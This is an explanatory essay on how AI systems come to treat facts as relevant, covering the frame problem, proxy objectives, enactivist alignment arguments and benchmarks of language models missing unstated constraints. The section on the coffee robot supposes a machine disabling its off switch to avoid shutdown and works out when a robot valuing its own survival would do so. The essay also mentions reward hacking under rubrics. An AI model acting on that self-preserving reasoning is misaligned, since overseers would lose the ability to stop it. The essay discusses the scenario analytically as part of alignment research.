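# What Counts as Relevant Information for AI Systems, and Who Decides

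## What relevance is and why machines find it hard

A fact is relevant to a decision if it bears on what someone should do, and most facts do not. Information scientists have studied relevance since the 1950s, when they began to build systems for finding documents. Philosophers and AI researchers came to it from other problems. Anything that has to act or answer questions, whether a librarian or a robot, has access to far more information than it can use. How an AI system comes to take account of the right facts, and who decides which facts those are, are still open questions.

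The computer scientist Astrid Rakow begins *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) with an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian crossing. If people want to cross, the car has to slow down, whatever the colour of their shirts or their exact number. But suppose the car also has the goal of keeping the journey short. A large group takes longer to cross, and past a certain size a detour becomes quicker than waiting. The added goal makes the number of people relevant, even though nothing on the street has changed.

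### The decision test

The case suggests that a fact is relevant to a decision when taking account of it could change which action is best, given a goal and the person or group who holds it. By this test, someone's intention to cross is relevant, shirt colour is not, and group size is relevant only if travel time counts. Rakow develops much the same idea into a formal method for engineers. She counts as relevant whatever is "necessary to know or to perceive in order to perform best", so that leaving it out makes the system do worse.

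Decision theory has a number for this, the value of information. Write $U$ for how well an outcome meets the goal, $a$ for an action, and $x$ for what one might find out about some unknown $X$. Then

$VOI(X) = E_x[\max_a E(U \mid a, x)] - \max_a E(U \mid a)$

The first term is the expected result of learning $x$ before choosing, and the second is the expected result of choosing without learning it. If the information is free, the difference is never negative. It is zero when the same action is best whatever $x$ turns out to be. The Stanford tutorial *Value-of-Information* states this as "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision."

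Suppose the group at the crossing is equally likely to be small, taking 5 seconds to cross, or large, taking 45, and a detour adds 20 seconds. A car that doesn't know the group's size should take the detour, because waiting would average 25 seconds. A car with a count can wait for small groups and drive around large ones, for an average delay of 12.5 seconds, so the count saves 7.5 seconds on average. If the large group takes only 15 seconds, waiting is best in both cases and the count saves no time. A fact can therefore be irrelevant to a choice even when it improves a prediction, as the count still does for the arrival time.

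Someone has to specify whose goal it is before anyone can apply the test. Whether the passenger gets carsick is relevant to how early the car should brake if the passenger's comfort is a goal, but it may not be relevant to anything if the car serves only a taxi firm that counts trips per hour.

Relevance also depends on timing. A car needs information about ice on the road ahead, but as Rakow points out, it doesn't need to check again a millisecond later on a cold January morning. If the car skids, its most pressing goal immediately changes, and so do the facts it needs. It also has to act on time, even when it lacks some of those facts. A car that can't find out whether the road is slippery still has to keep driving, because it can't suddenly stop.

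The test concerns what *ought* to make a difference. What does make a difference inside a machine is a separate matter, and here shirts come back in. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three 2023 car models with automatic emergency braking at a dummy crossing a dark track at 25 mph. In the results, which it published as IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. With white clothes the Honda shed none of its speed on the unlit road, 95% under weak lighting and 62% under stronger lighting. Three cars and one dummy make a small test, and IIHS does not know why the strips had this effect. Still,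 the clothing ought to have changed nothing about whether to brake, and it changed a great deal. (To the engineer who has to choose the sensors, clothing is of course highly relevant. That is a different decision.)

### Five kinds of relevance

Information scientists only gradually came to define relevance in terms of people and their goals. In 1971 William Cooper proposed a purely logical definition, in which one sentence is relevant to a second if it belongs to a minimal set of premises that entails the second. Two years later Patrick Wilson tried to improve on this by adding the user's situation, goals and the information they already have. By the 1990s there were so many definitions that Tefko Saracevic, in *Relevance reconsidered* (1996), sorted them by the relation each one describes. One side of each relation is the texts that a search system retrieves or could retrieve.

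| Kind | Other side of the relation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| System | the query, as the system's own procedure matches it | how well the procedure does against others |
| Topical | the subject of the query | whether the text is about it |
| Cognitive | what the user knows and wants to know | novelty, informativeness, quality |
| Situational | the user's task or problem | usefulness in deciding, less uncertainty |
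| Motivational | the user's intents, goals and motivations | satisfaction, success |

A woman finds the night before a flight that her passport has expired, and types "passport renewal" into a search engine. The top result is the official page on renewing by post, which takes six weeks. The page matches her words and is about exactly what she typed, so its system and topical relevance could hardly be higher. If she renewed by post last time, she will learn little from it. It is also useless for her immediate problem. She needs the phone number of an office that issues passports the same day, which may be on a page that never uses the word "renewal". If she is flying to her brother's wedding, the most useful thing she could learn may be that she can cross the border with her identity card, which is not about renewing passports.

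The decision test is closest to situational relevance, and motivational relevance supplies the goal. Saracevic argues that the kinds of relevance depend on each other and that motivation in all likelihood governs the rest, and he doesn't pick one kind as the real one. He also notes that designers and programmers build their assumptions about relevance into the system, so they partly decide what a search engine treats as relevant. Users have even less influence on what an autonomous car treats as relevant, since nobody types a query. The car's need for information comes entirely from the goals that somebody gave it.

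### The frame problem

None of this explains how a machine could find the relevant facts. AI researchers first met that problem in formal logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to prove formally that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. To complete the proof, they had to assume, among other things, that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

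The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, an entry by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, has a smaller example. One rule states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object puts it in the new place. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Adding a statement that it does not (a "frame axiom") solves this case, but nearly every pairing of an action with a property needs its own frame axiom. $M$ actions and $N$ properties therefore require almost $MN$ frame axioms, so a modest world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000.

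Instead, one wants to write a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't accommodate this rule, because the rule has endless exceptions (moving the object into a pot of paint, for instance), and in classical logic a new premise can add conclusions but never cancel one. Researchers therefore built logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. This took years and produced some embarrassing failures on toy examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the logical problem as more or less solved. McCarthy (1985) already thought so in his notes on a text by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for this narrow puzzle and find another name for the general one.

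Dennett used the name "frame problem" for something much larger than the original technical problem, and most people now know it from his robots. In his *Cognitive Wheels*, a robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The last model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of them to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

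R2D1 fails because finding out that a fact is irrelevant takes about as much work as using it. Dennett writes that a robot needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first looking through it all. His example is making a midnight sandwich. He would have acted differently had he known that the turkey was poisoned or that the knife was too weak to spread mayonnaise, so both matters are relevant by the decision test, as are countless others like them. Yet he makes the sandwich without running through them. The test works as a definition of relevance, but it is hopeless as a procedure for checking facts one by one.

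The number of facts is only part of the problem, because facts also matter in combination. It didn't matter that the bomb was on the wagon until R1 planned to move the wagon. Fifty facts can be combined in more than $10^{15}$ ways. Giving a logical reasoner extra rules about what is relevant doesn't help either. Dennett cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's point that such a reasoner still derives all the useless conclusions, and then derives further statements about how useless they are.

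Writing down which facts are relevant in which context also leads to a regress. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant fact may be that it can now fill the cup, if it is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare, if it is cleaning the cupboard. To apply the right rule, the robot must recognise the context it is in, and it can do so only by picking out the relevant features of the scene, which was the original problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection to the whole programme of writing the rules down.

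Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, generalised the worry. He argued that nothing settles in advance what may bear on a belief, so a reasoner faces "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast search does not remove this problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it is a mystery how anything could work out that those were the things to look up.

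Not everyone accepts that there is one deep problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the logical puzzle. That seems right as a point about the history of the term, but it does not answer the objections. A logic of defaults lets a machine assume that most things stay the same, but does not determine which few it should examine.

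A more damaging reply comes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who study communication. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, deny that people do what Fodor finds so mysterious. Someone cooking for Granny settles on osso bucco because she likes Italian food, and forgets that she once complained about the quality of veal. People use some of the relevant evidence and never all of it. On their account relevance has a cost side: the more a piece of information changes what one believes, the more relevant it is, and the more effort it takes to process, the less. One starts with whatever is most noticeable and comes most readily to mind, and drops a line of thought when it stops paying. (So their "relevance" is narrower than the decision test in one respect. A fact that would change the best action may still not be worth digging for.)

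Fodor's answer to replies of this kind is that any search has to stop somewhere, and saying that people have limits does not explain how they set them in the right place. Sperber and Wilson's explanation is that evolution and learning have tuned human attention and memory so that what comes easily to mind tends to matter. That is plausible for people, but machines did not evolve, so something else has to determine what they attend to first.

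Large language models get their sense of relevance from training on human text. They don't store the world as a list of sentences to check, which was the assumption that made the frame problem so hard. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested 13 models on a version of the problem. Each model received ten facts about a city, including an apartment building close to collapse, an ice cream giveaway and mimosas in bloom, and had to sort out which ones affected a walk to the library. It then had to replan around a closed path and an extra trip to a museum. Several commercial models did consistently well over five attempts, while the small open models varied. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones. The results suggest that some models can pick out the relevant facts from a short list. They are weaker evidence on Fodor's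 question, because Oka supplied the ten facts, and the hard part is choosing them from everything that is true of a city.

### Features, weights and rewards

Engineers who want a system to attend to the right things have a small vocabulary for it. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation or an answer, such as the distance to a person or the length of a reply. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and the system tries to make the score as high as it can. In the simplest kind the score is a sum,

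$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$

where each $f$ is a feature and each $w$ is its *weight*, the number that says how much the feature counts. A car might lose 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for every second of travel, with a weight of zero on shirt colour, so that the score ignores it.

A fact can be relevant even if it has no weight in the score. Ice on the road may not appear in the score, but it is relevant because it changes which action will avoid a collision, which does appear. The weights express what matters for its own sake, and other facts are relevant because of what they reveal about those things.

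A feature can also drop out because its weight is zero, which someone can later correct, or because it is missing from the list, which no adjustment of the weights can fix.

The goal a system is given is nearly always a *proxy objective*, a stand-in for what people want. The car's score covers only collisions and time, but its passengers also want a smooth ride, and people on the crossing don't want to be frightened. If the decision test uses the proxy as the goal, a pedestrian's fright is irrelevant so long as nobody gets hit, but if it uses what people want, that fright may be a reason to brake sooner. The car could therefore judge relevance perfectly by its proxy and still ignore something that matters to people. This is why some writers treat alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, as a problem of relevance.

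### Who fills in the list

Somebody or something has to supply the features and the weights, and there are broadly three ways to do it.

Designers can list what is relevant in advance. Rakow's approach assumes that engineers have already written down a model of the car's world, the things its beliefs can represent, and its goals in order of priority. Older AI programs relied on stereotyped scenes that specified what to expect and what to notice. Dennett saw these as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems a system was likely to meet. The programs did well when events matched the scenes, but could not recover from other situations until a designer patched them. Whoever writes the list decides what is relevant, usually long before the situation arises.

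A system can instead learn what counts from people's choices. People compare many pairs of drives through the same crossing and say which drive in each pair was better, and the system finds the weights that best explain their answers. Nobody has to state a rule, which is a great advantage when people can recognize a good drive but can't say why it's good. But choices are ambiguous evidence. If every gentle drive in the set was also slow, nobody can tell from the answers whether people cared about gentleness or speed. The people who make the choices decide what counts, and so, to an extent that is easy to overlook, does whoever picks the drives to compare.

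The system and the user can also settle what is relevant as they go, through questions, corrections and objections, which is called *negotiated relevance*. For example, the car asks whether the passenger is in a hurry, and the passenger complains about the braking. This approach suits facts that designers couldn't foresee and the user's earlier choices didn't reveal, such as tonight's wedding. But it takes the user's time and attention, and it still leaves the system with a good deal of influence, because a passenger seldom thinks to bring up something the car didn't ask about.

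Most working systems would combine these approaches. A manufacturer might choose the sensors, learn the weights from drivers' preferences, and give the passenger a "hurry" button. The button can then work only with the factors on the list. If nobody included the comfort of people on the crossing, pressing the button will reduce their comfort without lowering the score.

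## Whether relevance comes from the goal or from the agent

Each of these methods begins with a goal, supplied by designers, users or a set of comparisons, and treats the facts that bear on that goal as relevant. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Michael Cannon argues instead that relevance depends first on what kind of being is judging. On this view, a machine very unlike people will tend to miss what matters to them, however carefully they write its goal.

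### The trouble with stating the goal

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the myth of King Midas to describe machines that do exactly what they are told. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he starved. If the goal is gold, whether a thing is edible is irrelevant under the decision test. It mattered to Midas, but it had never occurred to him that he needed to say so.

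Cannon sees most work on alignment as an attempt to repair the wish, on the assumption that everything relevant will follow from a properly stated goal. Engineers might add food and family as exceptions, but someone has to think of every exception, and a goal such as stopping climate change needs a great many. One efficient way to stop climate change is to get rid of people, and nothing in the stated goal counts against it.

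Russell's answer is that nobody should try to write the values down. He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A machine built like this would treat Midas's wish as evidence of what he wants. It would ask before turning his bread to gold, and it would let him switch it off.

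Cannon replies that this is still a way of specifying the goal, one level up. "Make gold" has become "find out what this person prefers and bring it about". People still write that objective from outside the machine, and everything relevant still has to follow from it. He adds that uncertainty makes a machine careful without guaranteeing that it will ever understand more. (He could have gone further. There is no end to the things an uncertain machine could ask Midas about, and to ask about the bread before the curtains it must already have some sense of what is relevant.)

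Russell could accept this description and carry on. An objective that comes from outside is a problem only if no such objective can work, and Cannon doesn't try to prove that. He instead points to how AI researchers usually define intelligence, as skill at reaching goals. A much-cited version by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defines it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Such a definition takes the goal as given and leaves out the ability to work out what the problem is, so researchers who accept it will naturally look for the fault in how someone phrased the goal. Cannon admits that he is largely stipulating that the mainstream shares this definition.

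### What matters to a cell

Enactivists hold that a living being's need to maintain itself determines what its world contains and what matters in it. Cannon explains the idea with a single cell.

A cell makes its own components, including its membrane, and these components sustain the reactions that make more of them. Enactivists call this circular process *autopoiesis*, or self-production. The membrane has to let matter and energy through, because a sealed cell would starve, but what passes through also disturbs the cell and could destroy it. The cell therefore has to constantly keep some substances and expel others, and if it gets this wrong for long, it stops existing. A car also takes in fuel and gives off exhaust, but a mechanic maintains it, and rust is bad only by its owner's standards.

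A cell has its own standards of relevance. Sugar is food only to something that needs to eat. Some differences in a cell's surroundings help or threaten it, and the rest don't matter to it. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for the way a living thing picks out the differences that matter. They matter to the cell because it can die, not because someone gave it a list of features or a reward function.

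On this view, different things can be relevant to two organisms in the same place. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) compare a single-celled paramecium with a porpoise. At the paramecium's size, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, so the water's thickness matters most. The porpoise barely feels that thickness and has to cope instead with how water flows around its body. Enactivists sum this up in the phrase "being defines a domain of relevance".

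### From similar beings to shared values

Cannon gets from cells to AI with two short arguments. The first concerns where values come from:

1. What an entity values is a function of what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to an entity is a function of the kind of being it is.
3. Therefore, what an entity values is a function of the kind of being it is.

He then uses that conclusion as a premise:

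1. What an entity values is a function of the kind of being it is.
2. Beings of similar kinds will have shared values.
3. Therefore, if AI and humans are beings of similar kinds, they will have shared values.

Cannon regards the alignment problem as almost identical to the frame problem in its broad sense, because both concern how anything picks out what is relevant. An organism deals with the frame problem by being alive, and he thinks an AI that was alive in the same way would frame problems much as people do. On this view, designers should make AI as close as possible to being the same sort of thing as humans.

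He tentatively suggests that AI should resemble humans in four ways. It should have a body, which gives it a place in the world. It should live in a physical and social environment, and be able to extend its reach with tools, as people do with phones. It should also be a precarious, metabolising system that has to keep itself going. This last requirement is by far the hardest to meet, since a robot with an internet connection already partly meets the other three.

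Cannon describes the choice as one between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth alignment. With low-bandwidth alignment, people specify values from outside and the AI reasons as they do, but it remains a machine. With high-bandwidth alignment, the AI arrives at the values from within because it is the same sort of being as people. He thinks the two are compatible and that high bandwidth is much harder to achieve. He also concedes that there may be a trade-off, since people want AI partly because it is unlike them, a machine that never tires, and making it more human would reduce that advantage. For example, an AI that could go hungry might understand why Midas needed to eat, but it would also want food for itself.

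### Similar beings with opposed values

Cannon himself gives the plainest counterexample to his premise that similar beings will have shared values. Humans are very similar to one another, and they have built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. He says similarity is far from guaranteeing alignment, which is a much weaker claim than his premise. He expects similar beings to share a problem-space, meaning the range of things that matter to them at all. Two people who disagree bitterly about climate policy, for example, both assume that the policy should leave people alive. This seems right, and it is the most persuasive part of the proposal.

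But agents who share a problem-space can find the same fact relevant and value it oppositely. Such cases are common, and Cannon does not discuss them. The price of a house matters as much to the seller as to the buyer, but the seller wants it high and the buyer wants it low. If each had a reward function, the price would have a positive weight in the seller's and a negative weight in the buyer's. The premise that values are a function of relevance alone is therefore false if "relevant" means only "makes a difference".

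An enactivist could answer that relevance already includes whether something is good or bad for the agent, since a cell treats a substance as food or poison. That saves the premise but doesn't produce alignment. If two identical cells share a dish with too little sugar, sugar is good for both, but whatever one absorbs, the other loses. Each cell maintains only itself, so adding more beings of the same kind can make conflict worse.

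There is also a gap between the two arguments. If values depend entirely on the kind of being, then beings of exactly the same kind share their values, but beings of nearly the same kind need not have similar values, because a small change in a function's input can change its output a lot. Perhaps people disagree because each is a slightly different kind of being. A designer who wants to make AI similar to humans would then have to choose which humans it should resemble, and Cannon's argument provides no basis for choosing.

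### A coffee robot that wants to live

Russell says of a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't finish the job once someone turns it off. This reason comes from the objective, so the machine doesn't need a survival instinct to have it.

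Russell's uncertain robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. She knows which it is, and will press the switch if the plan is bad. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected result is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If it leaves the switch alone, she stops the bad plan, and the expected result is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The difference of 4 is the value of the information the robot gets from her decision.

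Now suppose that the robot is the kind of being Cannon recommends, and its own continued existence is worth an amount $S$ to it. Disabling the switch is then worth $4 + S$. Leaving it alone is worth $8 + 0.8S$, because there is a 20% chance that she turns the robot off. Leaving the switch alone is better only if $S$ is less than 20, which is the harm the bad plan would do to her. If $S$ is more than 20, the robot will disable the switch, even though it cares about her preferences and is as uncertain about them as Russell wants it to be.

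Cannon doesn't consider this case. Russell's principles rule it out, since a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences has $S = 0$. An enactivist can't set $S$ to zero so easily, because the other values are supposed to come from self-maintenance. According to Jaeger and colleagues, a living thing's minimum standard is "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". People sometimes die for others, so a living being need not put its survival first. But a designer would have to reproduce that part of human nature too, and Cannon's four respects don't explain how.

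### Can an algorithm find what is relevant?

Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger claim than Cannon's, that no algorithm can fully capture *relevance realisation*, the process by which an organism turns a vague situation into a definite problem. (This differs from Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, which Jaeger and colleagues take to be about communication.) An algorithm works in what they call a small world, where someone has already fixed what the symbols can represent and what would count as a solution, while organisms live in a large world, where nobody has fixed these things in advance.

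One of their reasons is that nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter in a situation. There may be infinitely many, since the world can be divided up in endless ways. Relevant features also share no trait that a general rule could be based on, just as no single trait makes an organism fit in every environment. If a program treats the choice of features as a search, it first needs a space to search. Choosing that space is another search, which needs its own space, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, for the reason Dreyfus gave. A programmer could supply several frames and a rule for switching between them, but Jaeger and colleagues count that as one larger frame.

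They also argue that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything. Even in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, someone outside the system chooses the reward. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, split this objection into the questions of whether a system can judge its own success and whether the standard of success is its own. By their account, systems that learn from labelled examples fail on both counts, and so do language models, which depend on outside signals to evaluate their output. They think reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, comes closer to the enactive ideal, though important elements are still missing or weak.

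The regress is a serious problem for a program that searches for its own frame. It is less clearly a problem for a system that gets a workable frame without searching, as organisms presumably do through evolution and a neural network might through training. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a frame from training still comes from outside, even when nobody wrote it down. But that objection is about where the frame came from, and a frame from outside may still work well.

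Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent and sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unproved. But mathematicians prove a great deal in incomplete systems, and Jaeger and colleagues grant that algorithms can mimic relevance realisation, at least superficially. Even if something always escapes the algorithm, people building AI systems still need to know whether it is trivial or as important as an apartment building about to collapse, and the argument doesn't settle that.

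Nobody has a good explanation of how organisms pick out what is relevant. Supporters of active inference, a theory on which an agent perceives and acts so as to keep its predictions about the world accurate, have claimed that it solves the problem. *What active inference still can't do* (2025), a critique in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, argues that their account is inadequate and that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. Jaeger and colleagues make the related objection that an agent can't decide how much weight to give a signal unless it already has goals. But our failure to explain how people do something is not evidence that machines can't do it. Engineers may well train a system that picks out what is relevant before anyone understands how.

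*Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models can now more or less realise relevance. It replies to Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who wrote in 2024 that no AI system comes close to doing so. According to the paper, their claim owed much of its force to past failures of AI, and language models have since overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge in practice. This leaves enactivists with a dilemma. Either language models are sense-makers despite having no living body, or competent language use doesn't require sense-making, which makes it hard to insist that human thought is bound up with lived experience. The paper recommends accepting language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, and asks enactivists to work out which parts of their theory depend on life.

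There may be a way out of the dilemma. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes a word's context, which includes the human practices it belongs to, from its co-text, the other words around it. Language models have only co-text, but they make up for the missing context remarkably well because they take their patterns from human language use, which is itself part of how people make sense of things. If so, a model gets its sense of relevance second-hand, from text written by people who had bodies and needed to eat, and whose concerns affected what they wrote.

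### What language models do with unstated facts

Oka's city guide test, with its ten facts and walk to the library, was an early attempt to test whether language models have overcome the problem in practice. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers on six criteria, including the selection of relevant information, adaptability and clarity, for up to 60 points. Over five attempts, ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28.0, and one scored zero every time. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.4, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 27.8. This difference would fit Durt's idea that people supply the sense of relevance, although a model that can't follow instructions will do badly on any test.

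The score of 53.6 is hard to interpret because the model that graded the answers was also one of the models tested, and no humans took the test. The test also gave as many points for clear explanations as for picking out the relevant facts, so the score partly reflects how well a model explains its choices.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 comes closer to the original difficulty, because it leaves out the fact that matters. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The question doesn't say where the car is, but a person immediately infers that it is at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that only 5 of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across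 repeated trials. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) calls the question a clean modern example of the frame problem.

A model may correctly answer "drive" because it has taken the car into account, or because driving is usually the safe answer to questions of this type. Li and colleagues separate these explanations by changing the errand. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, they should walk, and a model that still recommends driving wasn't basing its answer on the need to bring the car. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit reverses the best choice. For instance, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. This is close to the decision test in experimental form, since the researchers change one fact and check whether the chosen action changes.

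Their measure, selectivity, is $S = p_A - p_R$, where $S$ is unrelated to the robot's $S$. $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the action that the hidden constraint requires when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same action after the edit removes the constraint. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of zero.

| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
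|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, though the comparison favours the raters because their judgments also determined which pairs went into the test. All ten models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. The exception was questions like the original, where something has to be physically present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

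Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models with downloadable weights. Distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there anyway. But the preference for walking weakened gradually with distance, much as it did when the errand was coffee. Six of the seven models switched to favouring driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Needing the car at the destination made the models favour driving more, but distance still largely determined the answer.

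Models often have the knowledge that their answers seem to lack. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are full of numbers but can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The best of 12 models caught the flaw and declined 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers chose requests that had already defeated a strong model, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. One model, GLM-5.1, recognised the flaw but complied anyway on 44% of the requests. When the researchers took cases of this kind and asked about the same fact without the task, the models could often supply it.

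These failures look more like that of Dennett's R1, which didn't use a fact it already knew, than that of R2D1, which never stopped sorting. Language models answer promptly but sometimes base their answers on the wrong fact. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the rates may be out of date.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It uses the theory of relevance realisation, which one of Jaeger's co-authors helped to found, to design a program that answers questions about large collections of documents. Its example is finding all of Dracula's victims in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship. This seems to have little to do with Dracula until one reads in the ship's log that the captain, whose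 crew has been vanishing, plans to tie his hands to the wheel.

The program, R3Con, first has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others, so a detail that first seemed unimportant can become relevant. It found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed on the deaths aboard the ship. On two benchmarks it beat the best rival by 19.9 and 8.4 percentage points. Some of the gain may come just from reading everything several times. Still, Theologitis and colleagues borrowed from enactivism the idea that relevance changes as an agent interacts with its surroundings, and a program with no life to protect can evidently use that idea. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that this is mimicry in a small world, because somebody supplied both the question and the documents. That is true, but most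 AI systems in use are also given their questions and documents.

### What each view asks of a builder

A builder who thinks that relevance comes from the goal should write a better goal. This can help a lot when the question is clear and the material is fixed, as with R3Con. For a system that acts in the world, Russell's principles avoid the need to list everything in advance, but the builder still has to decide what counts as evidence of a preference. Past behavior may not reveal every preference. Midas, for example, had probably never done anything to show that he didn't want his bread to turn to gold.

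If relevance comes from the agent, the builder needs a different kind of system. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes machines whose internal condition affects what they do and learn, much as an organism's survival limits affect its behavior and learning. A robot might attend to different things as its battery runs down. But if an engineer chose the battery level that counts as too low, the standard still comes from outside, and Cannon's complaint about Russell applies here too. If the robot sets its own standards, people no longer decide what it finds relevant, and the off-switch problem returns. Jaeger and colleagues would deny that any program sets its own standards, since they think only organisms have goals of their own.

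The remaining option is for people to supply relevance, as they already do for language models, according to Durt. Li and colleagues tried the simplest version, adding a clause that states the hidden fact, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This improved Llama 4 Scout's results by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's grey fabric. It made less difference to models that rarely missed the constraint.

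Telling a model to look for the missing fact worked less well than stating it. When Li and colleagues asked four models to list the necessary conditions before answering, none became clearly more selective, and GPT-5.4 became slightly less so. Jo raised one model's success on the car wash question from 0 to 85% with a prompt that made it reason in structured steps, and Wu and colleagues also report large gains from prompting. But in both cases the prompt may simply have made the model favour driving or become suspicious of every request. Stating the fact is more dependable, provided that someone thinks to state it. Like Midas, who didn't think to exclude food from his wish, people who ask about the car wash don't think to mention that the car has to come along.

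## Listing the relevant features in advance

Midas in effect listed a single relevant feature when he made his wish. Engineers list more features, but the procedure is the same. They choose the features and their weights, then leave the system to find the behaviour with the highest weighted sum, $R = w \cdot \phi$, where $w$ is the weights and $\phi$ the features.

The main advantage of this method is that people can read, audit and argue about the list before anyone uses the system. For example, anyone who sees that the car loses 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for every second of travel can work out that it would accept a 1% risk of a collision to save 11 seconds. The risk lowers its expected score by 10 points, while the delay would lower it by 11. If an inspector objects, the manufacturer can raise the collision penalty, and the inspector can check the new number.

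Researchers now train language models with lists of this kind, called rubrics. A rubric gives the criteria for a good answer to one particular question. A second model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the answer earns the weighted share of criteria that it meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula as

$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 3 scores 0.7. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain the appeal: people can read and adjust the criteria, whereas a single overall mark leaves the grader to decide what quality means. They add that a rubric is still a proxy objective.

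### Working out what the system must know

Rakow's formal method is meant to determine, early in the design of a safety-critical system, which sensors to install, since engineers can't work that out from a list of goals alone. The engineers supply a world model, ranked goals and possible beliefs. An algorithm then calculates how many of the goals, taken in order, a car could achieve if it observed everything in the model directly. Next, the algorithm checks whether a car with only the proposed sensors, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs could do as well. If so, the algorithm tries removing some of these. A combination counts as relevant if it is sufficient and removing any part of it would make performance worse.

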